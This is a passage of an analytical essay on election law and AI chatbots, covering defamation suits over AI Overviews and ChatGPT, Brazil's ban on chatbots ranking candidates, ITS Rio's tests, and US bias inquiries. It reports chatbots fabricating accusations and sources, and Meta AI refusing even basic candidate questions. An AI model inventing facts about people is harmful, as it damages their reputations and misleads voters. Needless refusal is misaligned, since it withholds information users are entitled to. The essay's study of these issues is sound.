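A statement is published once one person other than its subject receives it, so an answer in a private chat can qualify. OpenAI argued early in the Walters case that ChatGPT's output was not publication, but Cason let the suit continue. Google did not make that argument against Starbuck, but argued that he had not said who received the 22 statements. For the purposes of its motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not invoke platform immunity.

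Starbuck answered that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that two strangers had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also cited output in which the AI "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he called a habitual liar. Adams accepted the number as possible because she could not draw conclusions against Starbuck before seeing any evidence. She warned that he might struggle to prove who had received the statements.

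The user count should carry little weight at trial, because a language model can make up a plausible number without consulting any records, just as it can make up a conviction. Google's logs would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now demand them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

Google also argued that Starbuck had "elicited" at least some of the answers himself, which would bar his claim. The argument has some merit, though Mind Matters (2025) mocked it as blaming the victim for asking the wrong question. If Vale's aides question a chatbot until it accuses her of bribery, they have found a defect in the product, but no voter has seen the accusation. Keene's case is different, because the murder claim appeared in a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth", and he alleges that relatives and friends saw the result.

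### Whether readers take the answer as fact

Walters lost on this point largely because the reader, Riehl, had reason to doubt ChatGPT. He knew from experience that it invented things, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings. According to the AEI commentary, ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have taken the accusation as fact.

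Few voters are in Riehl's position. Google cited *Walters* in both of its cases, but it persuaded neither judge. Durkin thought that someone who types a name into Google wants facts, while Riehl had asked a chatbot to write something for him and had many signs that the result was wrong. Adams noted that Cason had ruled only after seeing the evidence. She added that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement if the reader would have understood that it was damaging.

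Google's source links did not help its defense. The Overviews about Keene linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claims about a life sentence, and Google argued that readers could easily have checked the page. Durkin replied that a citation makes a statement look like a summary of something verified, so many readers would see no reason to click. This matters for election questions because providers promote source links as a safeguard. Links help voters who open them, but they can make a false statement more believable to voters who don't.

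### Disclaimers

Google says every AI Overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes". Keene says his lawyers ran test searches and saw no notice. Judge Durkin left that factual dispute for later, and Judge Adams declined to consider warnings without knowing what they said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. Both judges have left open whether a general warning can defeat a claim.

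If a disclaimer can defeat a defamation claim, there will be few cases left to bring, as Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, his post on the Walters judgment. A provider could avoid all liability for its answers by putting one line under each of them. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, AI companies can argue for such a rule on the ground that guidance on responsible AI use is to verify outputs before relying on them, so no reasonable person takes an output as a statement of fact. That may be true of a company with staff to check the work, but it is a poor description of a voter who looks up a senator on her phone. She cannot know from a warning that some answers are wrong which sentence to doubt.

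Disclaimers should count for more when they are specific. A provider that displayed "I found no source for this" with the bribery sentence could reasonably argue that nobody should have taken the sentence as established fact.

### Fault

A private person who sues for defamation in the United States usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. Cason rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, under which any company operating a language model would have to pay for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading.

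The Supreme Court ruled out liability without fault for defamation in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), although some people would hold chatbot makers strictly liable, as makers of dangerous products often are. The standard of care therefore matters a great deal. Goldman sees a problem with judging a provider by its industry's practices, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard itself. Smaller companies might not be able to afford to meet that standard.

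### Actual malice, and whose state of mind counts

As an incumbent, Vale would need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, not just negligence. Her opponent would need the same, because the rule also covers candidates for public office.

A program has no state of mind in the legal sense, so a court has to look for one among the company's employees. *Sullivan* requires a plaintiff to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. The Times had stories in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew the ad was false. The same reasoning should apply to a search index. Google's systems held a link to Keene's Wikipedia page, but that does not show that anyone at Google knew about the Overview's error.

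It is unclear which people at an AI company are responsible. The engineers who trained the model have probably never heard of most of the people it describes, and the lawyers who receive complaints did not build the model. Adams left the question open because managing an AI system is "certainly a team effort", and she did not rule out the legal department.

Walters tried to show actual malice by pointing to OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Cason found this insufficient because nobody at the company had any way of knowing that this particular answer would probably be false. Goldman reads her ruling to imply that taking steps against hallucinations rules out actual malice. That reading may go too far, because a company can work hard on accuracy in general and still ignore a specific falsehood it knows about.

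Starbuck also alleges, more boldly, that Google deliberately built its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. As support, he says the AI "admitted" it. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. The admission has the same weakness as the count of 2.8 million users. Internal emails or training instructions that targeted Starbuck would be real evidence.

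Adams also counted the AI's made-up sources in Starbuck's favor, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of malice. This reasoning fits journalists because a reporter who invents a source knows it doesn't exist. It is harder to apply to a model that generates a nonexistent citation when no employee is reviewing its output.

### What a complaint changes

A complaint gives at least one person at the company knowledge of a specific falsehood. A complaint to a newspaper often comes too late to matter, because what counts is what its staff believed when they printed the story. A chatbot generates the statement again for each user, so the complaint comes before every later answer that repeats it.

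Starbuck's case depends heavily on this timing. He first complained publicly in December 2023, about Bard, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. The following February, she wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent written notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and Google's legal department received both. All 22 statements in his suit date from August 14 or later. Adams had not seen the notices, but she reasoned that if Starbuck could prove they identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted but did nothing, that would be evidence of actual malice.

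Keene complained three times in mid-2025, and he says Google apologized and blamed an unknown AI error. His amended complaint of October 14, 2026 says an Overview still said he was serving a life sentence more than a year later, on June 15, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The site reports that the court is treating him as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. The repeated life sentence is his best evidence of that. Some newer statements help him less. In September 2026, an Overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he denies, but he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997. Google would not have learned that "kingpin" was false from a complaint about an invented life sentence.

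Even a company that wants to correct an error may find it hard, because a model can produce the same accusation in different words. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage. Blocking a person's name works, but it is a crude remedy. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write the name Brian Hood, apparently because of a filter. The filter kept ChatGPT from calling the mayor a criminal, but also from telling his constituents anything about his record.

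Officeholders could exploit a rule that treated every complaint as proof that the company knew a statement was false. A politician could deny an accurate report of an investigation and then threaten to sue each time a chatbot repeated it. A company that receives a complaint from a senator may decide that it is safest to stop answering questions about her. She may also have other ways to press the company, as Senator Marsha Blackburn did when she complained to Google about its Gemma model.

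US law offers some protection against this, because a bare denial does not prove that a statement is false or that the publisher knew it was. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that people accused of wrongdoing deny it so often that a denial by itself hardly alerts a careful reporter to an error. *Sullivan* also found that the Times's refusal to retract the ad when the commissioner asked was not adequate evidence of malice, but left open whether a refusal ever could be. Adams cited later decisions that say it can.

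The provider should therefore judge a complaint by the evidence that comes with it. Hood could point to public records of who had faced charges. Vale would have more trouble, because prosecutors often refuse to confirm or deny that they are investigating someone. But the provider can check whether any source supports its statement without settling whether she is telling the truth. If the only relevant articles are about her colleague, it should withdraw the claim. If a reputable newspaper has reported an investigation of Vale herself, the answer can attribute the claim to that newspaper and include her denial.

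### Damage

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, so his claim would have failed even if he had won on every other issue. He could not collect punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, the ABA Journal reported. Wolf River, by contrast, can name the customer, date and price of a contract it lost.

A politician's losses are harder to measure. Many states presume that a false accusation of a serious crime causes harm, but when the statement involves a matter of public concern, the Constitution allows presumed damages only with proof of actual malice. Vale could try to show that she lost a donor or an endorsement, but she could hardly prove that a chatbot made her lose an election. Distress may be enough in some states. Google argued that Starbuck's case fell under Tennessee law, which does not presume damage, and Adams found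 that Starbuck's fear of attacks on himself and his family met even that standard at this stage.

### German injunctions

German law gives victims of false statements a quicker remedy. A court can order a speaker to stop repeating a false factual claim without finding that anyone was at fault. The speaker usually also has to prove that a damaging claim is true, whereas in the United States Vale would have to prove it false.

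In September 2025, Campact, a German organization that runs political campaigns, obtained a preliminary injunction against xAI from the Hamburg Regional Court. The Grok account on X had falsely claimed that taxpayers' money funded the group, heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported. The injunction bars xAI from spreading the claim through the account. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, not merely because Germans can use Grok. The case is close to politics because a claim that the government funds a campaign group can damage the group's credibility with voters.

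On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted two publishers a preliminary injunction against Google. In January, a search for one publisher and the German word for a fraud scheme had produced an AI Overview that linked the companies to scams. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word "scam", according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The official text (Gesetze Bayern, 2026) lists the banned claims, including that one publisher lures customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and keeps demanding money after they have paid. The court rejected part of the publishers' request. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000, PPC Land reported.

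The Munich court also held that AI Overviews have no free-speech protection because they come from an algorithm, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Google said it would appeal. If the ruling stands, it goes further against providers than any of the US cases, and it could restrict accurate criticism as well as falsehoods. Unlike a newspaper that accuses a minister of corruption, a chatbot provider has no reporter's notes or witnesses of its own to support the accusation, so it may withdraw a true claim because it cannot prove it.

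### Applying the law to the bribery accusation

Suppose a voter asks about Vale on October 1, and the chatbot answers that prosecutors investigated her for bribery. The voter sends a screenshot to Vale's campaign. Vale can show publication, and most readers would take the sentence as fact, especially if it comes with a link. She would still probably lose a US suit, because nobody at the provider knew about the sentence or had any particular reason to doubt it.

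On October 3 Vale's lawyers send the provider the screenshot, the wording of the question and the articles about her colleague. An employee reads the letter, agrees that the chatbot has confused two people, and does nothing. On October 20 the chatbot gives another voter the same sentence. Vale now has a plausible case for actual malice, because someone responsible knew that the claim was false and let the system keep making it. The case would be weaker if the provider had installed a fix in good faith and it had failed, because that looks more like negligence.

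None of this would give Vale a judgment before a November election. Walters waited nearly two years for a judgment and lost. The letter is more useful to her than the lawsuit because it might get the sentence corrected while voters are still deciding.

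## The case for barring AI systems from rating candidates

Defamation law deals with one false sentence at a time, and only after the politician has found it. Some election officials and civil society groups want a broader rule that would bar AI systems from rating candidates or recommending a vote. A system that declines to do either is abstaining, whether the law requires it or the provider chooses it. Brazil's electoral court required abstention for the October 2026 general election, and most of the evidence about how a ban works comes from Brazil.

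### Private advice from a few companies

Candidates don't see the answers a chatbot gives voters in private, so they cannot reply to them or check whether the chatbot treats their opponents better. A newspaper endorsement is public, so the rejected candidate can read it and respond publicly.

Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, rely heavily on this point in defending Brazil's rule. They work for ARTIGO 19, Aláfia Lab and IRIS, three of the groups that proposed it. They argue that chatbots give wrong answers in private, personalized conversations, so outsiders can hardly detect errors, bias or unequal treatment of candidates. People with little practice in judging sources may believe what they read. A chatbot can also repeat a false claim from a page that another AI system wrote, which makes the claim look better supported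 than it is. Aláfia Lab found in 2025 that 9.7% of Brazilians already used chatbots as a source of information, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34.

Chatbots can also be persuasive. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots instructed to argue for a candidate shifted some voters' preferences by several points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to do this, so the experiments are better evidence of what a provider could do than of what usually happens. But an assistant may favor some parties without anyone intending it, as the Dutch data protection authority found when it tested chatbots before the country's 2025 election.

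People who want AI systems to abstain from rating candidates worry that a handful of companies could advise a whole electorate, and that one change to a model could shift the advice for millions of people at once. Voters have always taken private advice from relatives and colleagues, but those advisers disagree with one another, and no company can change all their minds overnight.

### Paragraph 1-C

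Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) runs the country's elections, judges disputes about them and writes detailed rules for each one. On March 2, 2026, its seven judges unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amended the court's 2019 resolution on election propaganda, number 23.610. Among other changes, it added paragraph 1-C to article 28.

The paragraph applies to companies that offer AI systems or "equivalent technology". They may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties. They also may not give opinions, indicate a preference, recommend a vote, or favor or disfavor anyone in the election, directly or indirectly. The ban applies even when the user asks. Two further items prohibit sexual images of candidates and election ads that amount to political violence against women.

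Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, said the ban should prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote. He contrasted digital campaigning with street campaigning, which he considered immune to algorithms. Cármen Lúcia, then the court's president, had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). Both concerns apply most clearly to recommendations. Nunes Marques did not explain why the ban also had to cover opinions and indirect ways of disfavoring a candidate.

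If Vale were running in Brazil, a chatbot could not call her one of the least effective senators or advise a vote for her opponent. The bribery accusation would count as disfavoring her even if it were true. Her 41 missed votes are harder to classify. A chatbot that gives the number to someone who asked about attendance is reporting a fact, but a judge could see indirect disfavoring if it picks out that number for someone who asked whether she deserves another term.

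The ban applies to the company offering the AI system, so human critics such as newspaper columnists can still rank the candidates and tell readers whom to choose, even though a chatbot on the same newspaper's website cannot. It is less clear whether the ban covers voting advice applications, which rank parties by a published formula and may involve no AI. If they count as "equivalent technology", Brazil has banned the kind of ranking that voters can most easily check.

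### Complaints and penalties

Paragraph 1-C has no penalty of its own. The TSE had limited power to create one, because the Elections Law, which authorizes these resolutions, forbids the court to use them to restrict rights or add new sanctions. A provider could also use that limit to challenge the ban itself, by arguing that the court has restricted speech without an act of Congress.

Existing penalties are poorly suited to chatbots. A breach of article 28 can lead to a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000, but the fine applies to the user responsible for the content, and to a candidate who knew about it and benefited. Congress wrote the rule for people who post campaign material, and a provider is not obviously a "user" of its own chatbot. A court may also suspend access to unlawful content for up to 24 hours. That makes sense for a web page, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there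 may be nothing to suspend except the service itself. An order to stop rating candidates, backed by a daily fine for disobedience, looks more practical.

Parties, coalitions, candidates and electoral prosecutors can bring complaints under the Elections Law. A voter who receives a recommendation can report it to the prosecutors but cannot bring the case. The prosecutors have been gathering evidence. In an agreement published by Brazil's federal prosecution service (MPF, 2026), they arranged with the research institute ITS Rio to monitor how AI tools affect the election.

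The TSE also relies on compliance plans, in which companies explain how they will follow its rules. On July 27, the TSE (2026) ordered several kinds of online service with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to submit plans by August 16, including services that let users generate content with AI. The TSE can ask smaller companies for a simplified plan, and the ban applies to them whether or not they file one.

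The order requires a company to give deadlines and expected results for each measure, not just general commitments, and the court can order a technical audit. Companies may keep technical evidence confidential, but they must publish at least a description of each measure and an overall figure for its results. For AI systems, the plan must describe the safeguards against content that favors candidates or recommends a vote. This requirement does not mention content that disfavors candidates, so a company could meet it in full without explaining how its chatbot handles criticism.

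In March, Boselli and colleagues worried that the plans might stay secret and that only companies selling political advertising would have to file them. The order dealt with both problems, but its penalties are still aimed at sellers of advertising. If a company fails to file, the TSE publishes the company's name on the court's website, can demand the missing information directly, and bars the company from the registration it needs to carry paid political content. A company whose plan the court finds inadequate can also lose that registration. OpenAI does not accept political ads, so losing the registration would not affect it.

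The order also allows lawsuits over breaches, and approval of a plan does not protect a company that breaks election law. Companies have until December 19, 2026, more than seven weeks after the last possible day of voting, to report on how their measures worked. The reports may help the TSE revise the rule, but they come too late to correct anything voters read during the campaign.

### Tests before and after the ban

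ITS Rio tested seven AI tools in March, before the TSE published the rule, and again in May. It described the March results in *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026) and the May results in *Boca de IA* (2026), a copy of which is in a prosecution file.

The researchers opened a new free account with each tool and started a new conversation for every question. They asked who was running for president, whom they should vote for and who was the best candidate. They also asked for the best candidate for governor in five states (Bahia, Goiás, Pará, Rio Grande do Sul and São Paulo) and the best presidential candidate on crime, health and the economy. Finally, they asked whether Brazilians could trust the voting system. The table shows the share of answers in which each tool ranked candidates. Its last row is calculated from the others.

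| Tool | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |
| Average without Meta AI | 77% | 74% |

On average, ranking became more common after the ban, but excluding Meta AI, it became slightly less common. In March Meta AI avoided electoral questions altogether. In early April Meta replaced the assistant's Llama model with one from its new Muse series, and by May every relevant answer contained a list, table or hierarchy of candidates. Some answers had a section on what social media users were saying, with links to Instagram and Facebook profiles. ITS Rio thinks the new model may explain the change.

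The other changes rest on very few answers. Judging from the questions and percentages, each tool appears to have given about eleven relevant answers, so one answer moves a score by roughly nine points. ChatGPT's rise and Perplexity's fall each reflect one answer. Claude and DeepSeek changed by about four answers each, which is harder to dismiss, though chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. By May there were also more polls and firmer candidacies to list, which could have produced more rankings with or without a ban.

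The definition of ranking matters even more. No court had yet interpreted paragraph 1-C, and ITS Rio found its four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest, prioritize) unclear, so it counted any ordering of candidates as a violation, whatever the criteria. That standard covers very different answers. Asked in May for the best presidential candidate, Claude gave an answer that resembles a news report. It declined to choose and then summarized the polls, starting with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was leading. Asked about crime, Grok gave the kind of advice the TSE set out to stop. Its "practical recommendation" was that Ronaldo Caiado had the best proven record of reducing violence in a state, and that Flávio Bolsonaro would suit voters who wanted a tougher national policy.

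Perplexity's answer about São Paulo falls in between. Asked who was best for governor, it called Tarcísio de Freitas the "strongest name", citing polls and the betting site Polymarket, which gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. A voter could easily mistake this forecast for a judgment that he was the best candidate. Brazil had banned prediction contracts on elections the month before.

A stricter reading of the paragraph would treat any ordering of candidates as a ranking. A chatbot then could not safely answer "Who is running for president?" because any list has to be in some order. Alphabetical or random order would probably solve this, but the resolution does not mention either. It is also unclear whether the paragraph applied in May, because it refers to "candidates" and parties do not formally register theirs until August.

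The tests therefore do not show that the ban backfired. But two months after it took effect, most of the tools tested still named front-runners when asked who was best, and at least one gave something close to a recommendation. AFP had likewise reported in April that chatbots were still answering "who is the best candidate?" Google told AFP that Gemini's responses follow from users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. That is no defense under paragraph 1-C, which applies even when the user asks.

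The results also partly support the worries behind the ban. In May, few tools mentioned Samara Martins, Hertz Dias or Rui Costa Pimenta, small-party candidates with little support in the polls. In March, DeepSeek had listed a civil society organization, Frente pela Vida, among the presidential contenders, and Perplexity had produced the false claim that there would be no presidential election in 2026. The overall error rate was only 4% in both rounds, and the errors in May were milder, mostly outdated party memberships. Meta AI's reversal is the best evidence for the worry about concentration, because one company changed one model and a tool that had refused to discuss candidates began ranking them in every answer.

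### What OpenAI promised the court

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed on the day of the deadline, describes several overlapping safeguards instead of a single election filter. Its clearest promises concern people who campaign. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse or redirect requests for prohibited campaign material and for help interfering in elections or discouraging voting. Its example is a user who wants messages urging a particular group of voters to support a candidate.

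OpenAI's commitment is vaguer for ordinary voters who ask whom to choose. Its safeguards are supposed to ensure "appropriate treatment" of requests for candidate rankings and voting recommendations, but OpenAI does not define this as refusal. ChatGPT could decline to name a favorite and then list the front-runners, as it did in ITS Rio's tests, and OpenAI could still consider that appropriate.

Other OpenAI policies are in tension with the Brazilian rule. The company's published guidelines discourage its models from avoiding a subject just because it is politically sensitive. Its political bias test of about 500 prompts counts unjustified refusals to discuss politics as a fault. A refusal that Brazilian law requires might count as justified, but the public version of the plan's testing section doesn't describe any test of whether ChatGPT ranks Brazilian candidates.

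OpenAI reports that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The figure is of little use to the TSE because it comes from a sample of ChatGPT's general traffic, most of which has nothing to do with elections. A tool could rank candidates every time a voter asked and still show a tiny rate of bias across all its conversations. A list ordered by accurate polls may also be unbiased and still break the rule.

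In the plan's summary table, OpenAI marked the evidence of results confidential for each of its neutrality measures. That seems hard to reconcile with the TSE's order, which requires an overall result for each measure to be public. The court may have seen more in the restricted version, but voters and rival candidates cannot tell from the public version whether the safeguards work.

OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for rankings and recommendations that outside apps display inside ChatGPT, because other companies supply them. For web search, it suggests treating the pages ChatGPT retrieves differently from the text it writes. Platforms draw similar distinctions when they claim immunity for other people's content. These distinctions could leave a large gap in the ban, because a voter who sees a ranking in the ChatGPT window may not notice or care who produced it.

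### South Korea's ban on scores and grades

South Korea restricts rankings without singling out AI. Article 108-3 of its Public Official Election Act allows media organizations and many civic groups to compare the policies and pledges of parties and candidates and publish the results. These organizations may not score, rank or grade candidates, or set up the evaluation panel in a way that helps or harms a particular candidate. They must also publish who made the comparison and the criteria and method used, and keep the records for six months after the election.

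A Korean newspaper could therefore report that one candidate's housing plan had no funding and another's did, but it could not give the plans 4 and 8 out of 10. Having a chatbot do the scoring would presumably make no difference, because the newspaper would still publish the scores. The article of the law applies less clearly to a private conversation, because it covers media organizations and groups that publish comparisons, and an AI company answering one user is not obviously either.

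The Korean ban is narrower than Brazil's because it restricts the form of a comparison and still allows criticism in words, but it is broader in that it also limits human journalists. Its disclosure requirements address the complaint that nobody can examine a chatbot's advice. Brazil's paragraph has no such requirements, and a Brazilian provider that ranked candidates would break the rule even if it published its criteria and all its results.

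### True criticism of incumbents

The most serious objection to Brazil's ban is that it covers true criticism. A voter may have good reason to ask what an incumbent has done badly, and an honest answer is likely to disfavor the incumbent. In ITS Rio's March tests, Claude answered the question about crime by describing each contender's plans. It also expressed doubt that the Lula government's proposed constitutional amendment on security would win votes for his party, and reported analysts' criticism of politicians who promise more police with less control. Both remarks could count as disfavoring under paragraph 1-C, even though a voter could learn something from the answer or dispute it.

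Supporters reply that the ban applies equally to every candidate and still lets chatbots provide facts. A chatbot can explain how to vote, summarize official programs and direct people to reliable sources. When DeepSeek declined in May to name the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, it suggested looking up the candidates' records and comparing their plans, and pointed to the electoral courts. Supporters could add that neutrality helps lesser-known candidates, because a chatbot that lists candidates by their poll standing gives the most attention to those who already get the most.

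The ban applies equally to all candidates, but it probably hurts challengers more than incumbents. An incumbent has a record in office for voters to ask about, and a challenger often depends on criticism of that record. The ban also stops chatbots from praising the incumbent, which partly offsets the challenger's loss, but incumbents can still publicize their achievements through official announcements and regular press coverage.

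Whether facts about candidates stay available depends on how cautious companies become. Meta AI's answers in March are a discouraging example, although it was refusing by choice and not because of the ban. It cited no official or news sources, and when a researcher asked only who was running for president, it replied that it had found no specific information about candidates for that year. DeepSeek's refusals were more helpful, but a vaguer rule gives companies more reason to copy Meta AI's earlier approach.

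In 2018, Brazil's Supreme Court unanimously struck down a similar restriction in the Elections Law, which forbade radio and television stations to broadcast opinions for or against candidates during the campaign, along with a ban on satire. Supporters of paragraph 1-C can answer that the earlier case protected journalists and comedians, who have views of their own to express. But viewers also had an interest in hearing the criticism, and voters who consult a chatbot have much the same interest.

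The ban on recommendations is easier to defend than the ban on indirect disfavoring. A voter who gets no recommendation can still ask about attendance, bills and spending, and reach her own conclusion. If the chatbot also leaves out unflattering facts, she may not know what to ask. The TSE could narrow the rule by ruling that stating accurate, relevant facts does not disfavor anyone. Without such a ruling, an incumbent in Vale's position could file a complaint over her 41 missed votes. The provider could not be sure of winning by proving that she missed them, because paragraph 1-C has no exception for true statements.

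## The case for policing political bias in AI answers

Brazil's rule bars chatbots from ranking candidates. Some officials in the United States, most of them Republicans, make the narrower complaint that companies sell chatbots as neutral and truthful, so a company cheats its users if its chatbot leans toward one party. They argue that a state can punish a company that hides a political slant for the same reason it can punish a car dealer who turns back an odometer.

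This approach reaches further than defamation law. Officials can act for customers who will never find out that a chatbot misled them, and they do not have to show that any politician was harmed. They could also object to an answer in which every sentence is true. Suppose a chatbot cites Senator Vale's 41 missed votes without mentioning that she was in hospital, but always explains the absences of senators from the other party. A voter who expected equal treatment has a fair complaint. The think tank FDD argues more generally in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now rely on AI systems for so much of their information that the systems' integrity is a consumer protection issue.

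### Missouri's letters

On June 23, 2025, the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Two weeks later, Missouri's attorney general wrote to four of the companies that make the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Where it ranked Donald Trump | Reasons it gave | Letter from Missouri? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Last | Statements seen as playing down white supremacist antisemitism | Yes |
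| ChatGPT | Last, with Joe Biden first | Equivocation about far-right violence; Biden's national strategy against antisemitism | Yes |
| Meta AI | Last, with Biden first | "Overreach" in threatening Harvard's tax exemption | Yes |
| Copilot | Declined to answer | None | Yes |
| Grok | First | Moving the US embassy to Jerusalem; the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states | No |
| DeepSeek | First | The same two policies, and an order protecting Jewish students | No |

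Andrew Bailey, the Republican attorney general of Missouri, sent the letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta on July 9 under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which prohibits deception in selling and advertising. In his office's accompanying press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, he called the answers "AI-generated propaganda masquerading as fact". He argued that the companies earn millions of dollars from Missourians while misdescribing what they sell.

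The letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025), wrongly lists Copilot among the three chatbots that ranked Trump last. The MRC article cited in the letter's first footnote reports that Copilot would not answer. The press release is inconsistent, since it includes Copilot among the chatbots that gave "deeply misleading answers" but names only the other three as having ranked Trump last.

Bailey asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice. He also demanded all documents about suppressing or demoting any input "to produce a deliberately curated response", and all records explaining why Copilot had ranked Trump unfavorably or favored certain accounts of the nation's founding. The Verge, as quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, noted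 that the first demand could cover virtually every document about training a language model. Microsoft could not have fully complied with the second, because Copilot had not ranked anyone.

The press release called the letters formal demands, but in the one to Microsoft, Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance". He requested answers at the company's earliest convenience and asked Microsoft to get in touch if it needed more than 30 days. Missouri law lets the attorney general issue binding demands for documents, but Bailey did not use that power here.

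He also threatened Microsoft's platform immunity, suggesting in the letter that the company might lose the federal "safe harbor" for "neutral publishers" if its answers were biased. This misstates the law, as Brown (2025) explained in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*. The immunity depends on who created the content, and a company does not lose it by being partisan.

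The inquiry has no known result. Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*, an entry in a database of government actions on technology, lists the letters but no later developments. Bailey left office that September for a senior post at the FBI, and his successor, Catherine Hanaway, does not appear to have sued any of the four companies or announced a settlement. The companies may have answered privately, or the office may have dropped the inquiry.

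### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to show that the company actually fooled anyone, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explained in a comment to the FTC.

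On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply this test to AI systems that a company steers toward a hidden ideological goal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) traces the proposal to a December 2025 executive order, in which President Trump told the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish the proposal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said public comments would help the agency write a final policy that advances the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

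Under this theory, companies advertise their AI systems as helpful and suited to many tasks, so customers expect the systems to aim for accuracy and do what the customer asked. A company that trains its system to serve some other aim without telling customers has misled them. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal is aimed at companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed ideological objectives. An ordinary hallucination involves no such steering, so the false sentence about Vale and bribery would probably fall outside the theory, even though it could hurt her more than any slant.

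A company can avoid the charge through disclosure. The FTC accepts in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception, if they make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of those its customers would expect. The further a model departs from those expectations, the more prominent the disclosure has to be, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. A provider could therefore sell an openly progressive or conservative chatbot, but could not sell that chatbot as impartial.

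The proposal could also cause trouble for companies that try to stay out of politics, because its basic theory doesn't distinguish training a system to abstain from training it to take a side. If a voter asks whom to vote for and the chatbot has been trained to decline, the provider has steered it toward an objective other than answering the voter's question. The FTC would probably not begin with such a case, and the provider could protect itself by publishing its policy.

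Much of the dispute over the proposal concerns discrimination rather than politicians. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that companies could get into legal trouble for training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* objects that Colorado's original law, since replaced, required measures against algorithmic discrimination but never expressly required ideological bias. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) likewise told the agency that state AI laws protect residents from harm and do not make companies build an ideology into their models.

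Other critics reject the theory itself. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) complained that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favors light regulation, found the proposal too vague to be useful and asked the FTC to explain how it would stay within the First Amendment.

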